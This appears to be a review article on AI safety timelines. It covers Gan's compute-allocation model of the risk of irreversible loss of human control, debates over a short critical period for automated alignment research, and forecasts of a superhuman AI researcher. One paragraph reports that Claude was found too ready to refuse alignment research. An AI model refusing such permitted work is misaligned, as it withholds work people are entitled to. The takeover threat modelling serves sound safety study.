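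dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

K is total computing power, x is the share used for capabilities research, and φ(F) represents the help AI gives to its own development. The rate of progress is proportional to the square root of x, so halving x only slows progress to about 71 per cent of its former pace. By the end of the period, φ is ten times its initial value.

The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which has a 75 per cent chance of happening if AI development proceeds at full speed. Part of the risk grows with every month that people use a capable model, and part comes from each advance to a stronger one. Safety research accumulates knowledge that reduces both parts for all later models. A pause therefore does little good unless researchers learn something during it, because people are still exposed to existing models.

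In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 1 per cent a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger about 5.8 times. In the main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the computing power goes to safety research, so the work takes about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the year's delay.

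The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. These times follow from Gan's figures:

| Productivity compared with the main scenario | Least time needed for safety research | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |
| 0.57 | 30 months | No, because no computing power is left for development |
| 1 | 17 months | Yes |
| 2 | 9 months | Yes, with much more time to spare |

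Gan proposes that the company first put all its computing power into safety research, then follow its original development path. After a year's growth in computing power, development would need only an eighth of the company's chips instead of half, and some or all of the rest could be used for further safety research. The company can keep both promises if safety research is at least about 0.7 times as productive as in the main scenario. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, but customers get no service for the first two years and lose 13 per cent of the service's value over five years. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, the initial research can last 7.5 months, and customers lose only 4.1 per cent over five years.

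The other paper considers smaller sacrifices. Customers give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months. Safety research gets the computing power, most of it early compared with when customers receive theirs. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. In both cases the policy removes slightly less than half of the cumulative risk, as Gan defines it. Taking computing power from capabilities research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

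That last finding depends on how the company divides its chips at the start. Slowing capabilities research delays both the release of the best models to customers and the point when chips no longer needed for that research can be used to serve them. But if capabilities research has more than about 64 per cent of the chips, a small cut causes little delay and becomes the cheaper option. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. Cutting capabilities research would also be more attractive if much safety knowledge came from time and experience rather than extra chips.

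Gan's main scenario assumes, very pessimistically, that as AI improves it makes capabilities research ten times as productive but does nothing for safety research. Progress in safety also depends on its share of the chips rather than the total, so having eight times as many chips at the end of the 18 months doesn't speed it up. The surge therefore accelerates only capabilities. Gan also considers that safety research might be more productive later, which would be a reason to postpone some of it, but waiting leaves earlier models more dangerous. He acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The percentages therefore show what follows from one set of assumptions and are not forecasts.

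### A critical 6 to 12 months

Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They reason that alignment research is limited by the ability of the people and AI systems doing it, so it will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. If agents made this research 20 times as fast, nine months of it would equal 15 years at the old pace.

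The position paper rejects this assumption, arguing that the main barriers are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity rather than on more intelligent AI. This capacity could include access to unreleased models, enough chips, people who can check results, and the authority to delay a release. Delays that seem minor now would matter much more in a short critical period. If a company takes six weeks to give a team access to a new model, review the team's findings and decide what to change, the team could complete only six rounds in nine months, however many agents it had.

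There is some evidence for this view. OpenAI reportedly failed to provide the promised chips, and Africa reports that staff at the UK's AI Security Institute found Claude too ready to refuse alignment research. Anthropic itself judged that its agents mostly lacked context and tools, which it was trying to provide through shared documents and software. A more intelligent model would not necessarily solve any of these problems.

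Alignment research also faces barriers other than institutions. Africa describes how a very strong team at Google DeepMind made slow progress on debate despite having access to automation. Among other problems, the AI juries judging the debates were too likely to make the same mistakes, and the team needed benchmarks to work towards. The agents that wrote two rejected papers for Kirgis and colleagues had plenty of budget left but lacked the judgement to use it well. Better institutions could help catch such failures, but a more capable agent might avoid them.

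*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) objects instead that no distinct period of this kind will occur. It argues that AI's abilities are uneven, so companies will deploy powerful agents widely at about the time AI becomes able to do expert research by itself. It also argues that there will be no single brilliant idea for an AI scientist to discover, because safety requires many imperfect layers of defence and a lot of work before and after deployment. The first point has held up fairly well. By August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work, though Claude led only about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

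These views imply different preparations. Africa, who expects a "crunch time", wants organisations to build research infrastructure now, hand routine execution to AI, and hire many people with good research taste. He recommends that funders support exploratory work and formalisation, and would regularly test new models on theory, risk modelling and choosing research directions. He has low confidence in some of this advice. The position paper's argument supports building up institutions first, while *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* favours safety infrastructure that will still be useful after deployment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want international cooperation, so that developers can slow down when they need to.

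Most of these preparations are compatible. The main conflict is over when to spend money, because someone who expects a short critical period has a reason to save funds until AI labour is better and cheaper. But if institutions are the bottleneck, waiting would be a mistake, since nobody can train reviewers or negotiate access to models within a few weeks.

### What forecasters expect

Researchers disagree widely about how soon AI could take over AI research. Of the 25 whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees at leading companies found explosive progress more plausible than academics did. Almost all interviewees favoured more transparency from companies, but they disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits. One professor expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that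 companies would try to remove people from the process. If they did, they might cut back the checks that alignment depends on.

The sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. Only 25 of 182 invited researchers agreed to take part, and seven were recruited from among people who had written papers about self-improving AI and related topics. The participants' fear of automation is also weak evidence about how productive AI would be at alignment research, since someone could expect AI to help alignment greatly and still worry that it would help capabilities more.

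The AI Futures Project has made more specific forecasts, which have changed rapidly. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only a slight further change. Their preferred method was to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and how quickly that gain is doubling.

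In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change to their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had given this only a 50 per cent chance before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

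Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so it excludes cases where alignment falls behind and developers respond by waiting, as Carlsmith's model would require. The forecasters also don't claim that alignment will be ready in time. Their definition concerns AI research as a whole, so an AI team that was mediocre at alignment could meet it if a company preferred that team for being far better at capabilities research.

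Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50 per cent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who fear AI disasters expect them to be a few years away.

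Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of AI progress rely too much on benchmarks. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts predict. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's AI could complete 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly than predicted. If Naam is right, alignment researchers have more time than the forecasts imply. But their work is often as messy as the work in his data, so AI would probably help them less than benchmarks suggest.

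Africa is the only one of these forecasters to give separate estimates for different alignment tasks. He made them in March 2026:

| Task | Example | When AI could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out specified work | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a test for a new kind of sycophancy | Week-long empirical projects by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
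| Formalisation | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold gain from AI as a sparring partner, with no major change before September 2027 |
| Conceptual and strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably last, with no date |

The date for open-ended work assumes that the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 129 days. If it doubled every 90 days, researchers could be managing mostly or entirely AI workers by mid-2027. Africa thinks theoretical and mathematical work may lag behind empirical machine learning by 6 to 12 months. He found hardly any quantitative evidence about formalisation, so this estimate relies mostly on researchers' opinions.

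Africa's schedule and the AI Futures forecast could both be right. Companies might then replace their capabilities researchers during 2027 while still needing people to decide what their alignment experiments should measure. The gap could also close suddenly. Africa thinks better tools for checking claims about alignment would do most to speed up the last two kinds of work, perhaps by generating predictions that researchers could test. He also thinks research taste might be a product of general reasoning, in which case training that improves capabilities would also improve taste.

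Judgement might also matter less than he expects. Carlsmith thinks developers could show that a system is safe by combining several independent lines of ordinary evidence. If that works, people would mainly need to weigh results from the kinds of research that AI can take over soonest. Africa considers the question important and unresolved, because some researchers suspect that aligning superintelligence will require arguments that people can't produce.
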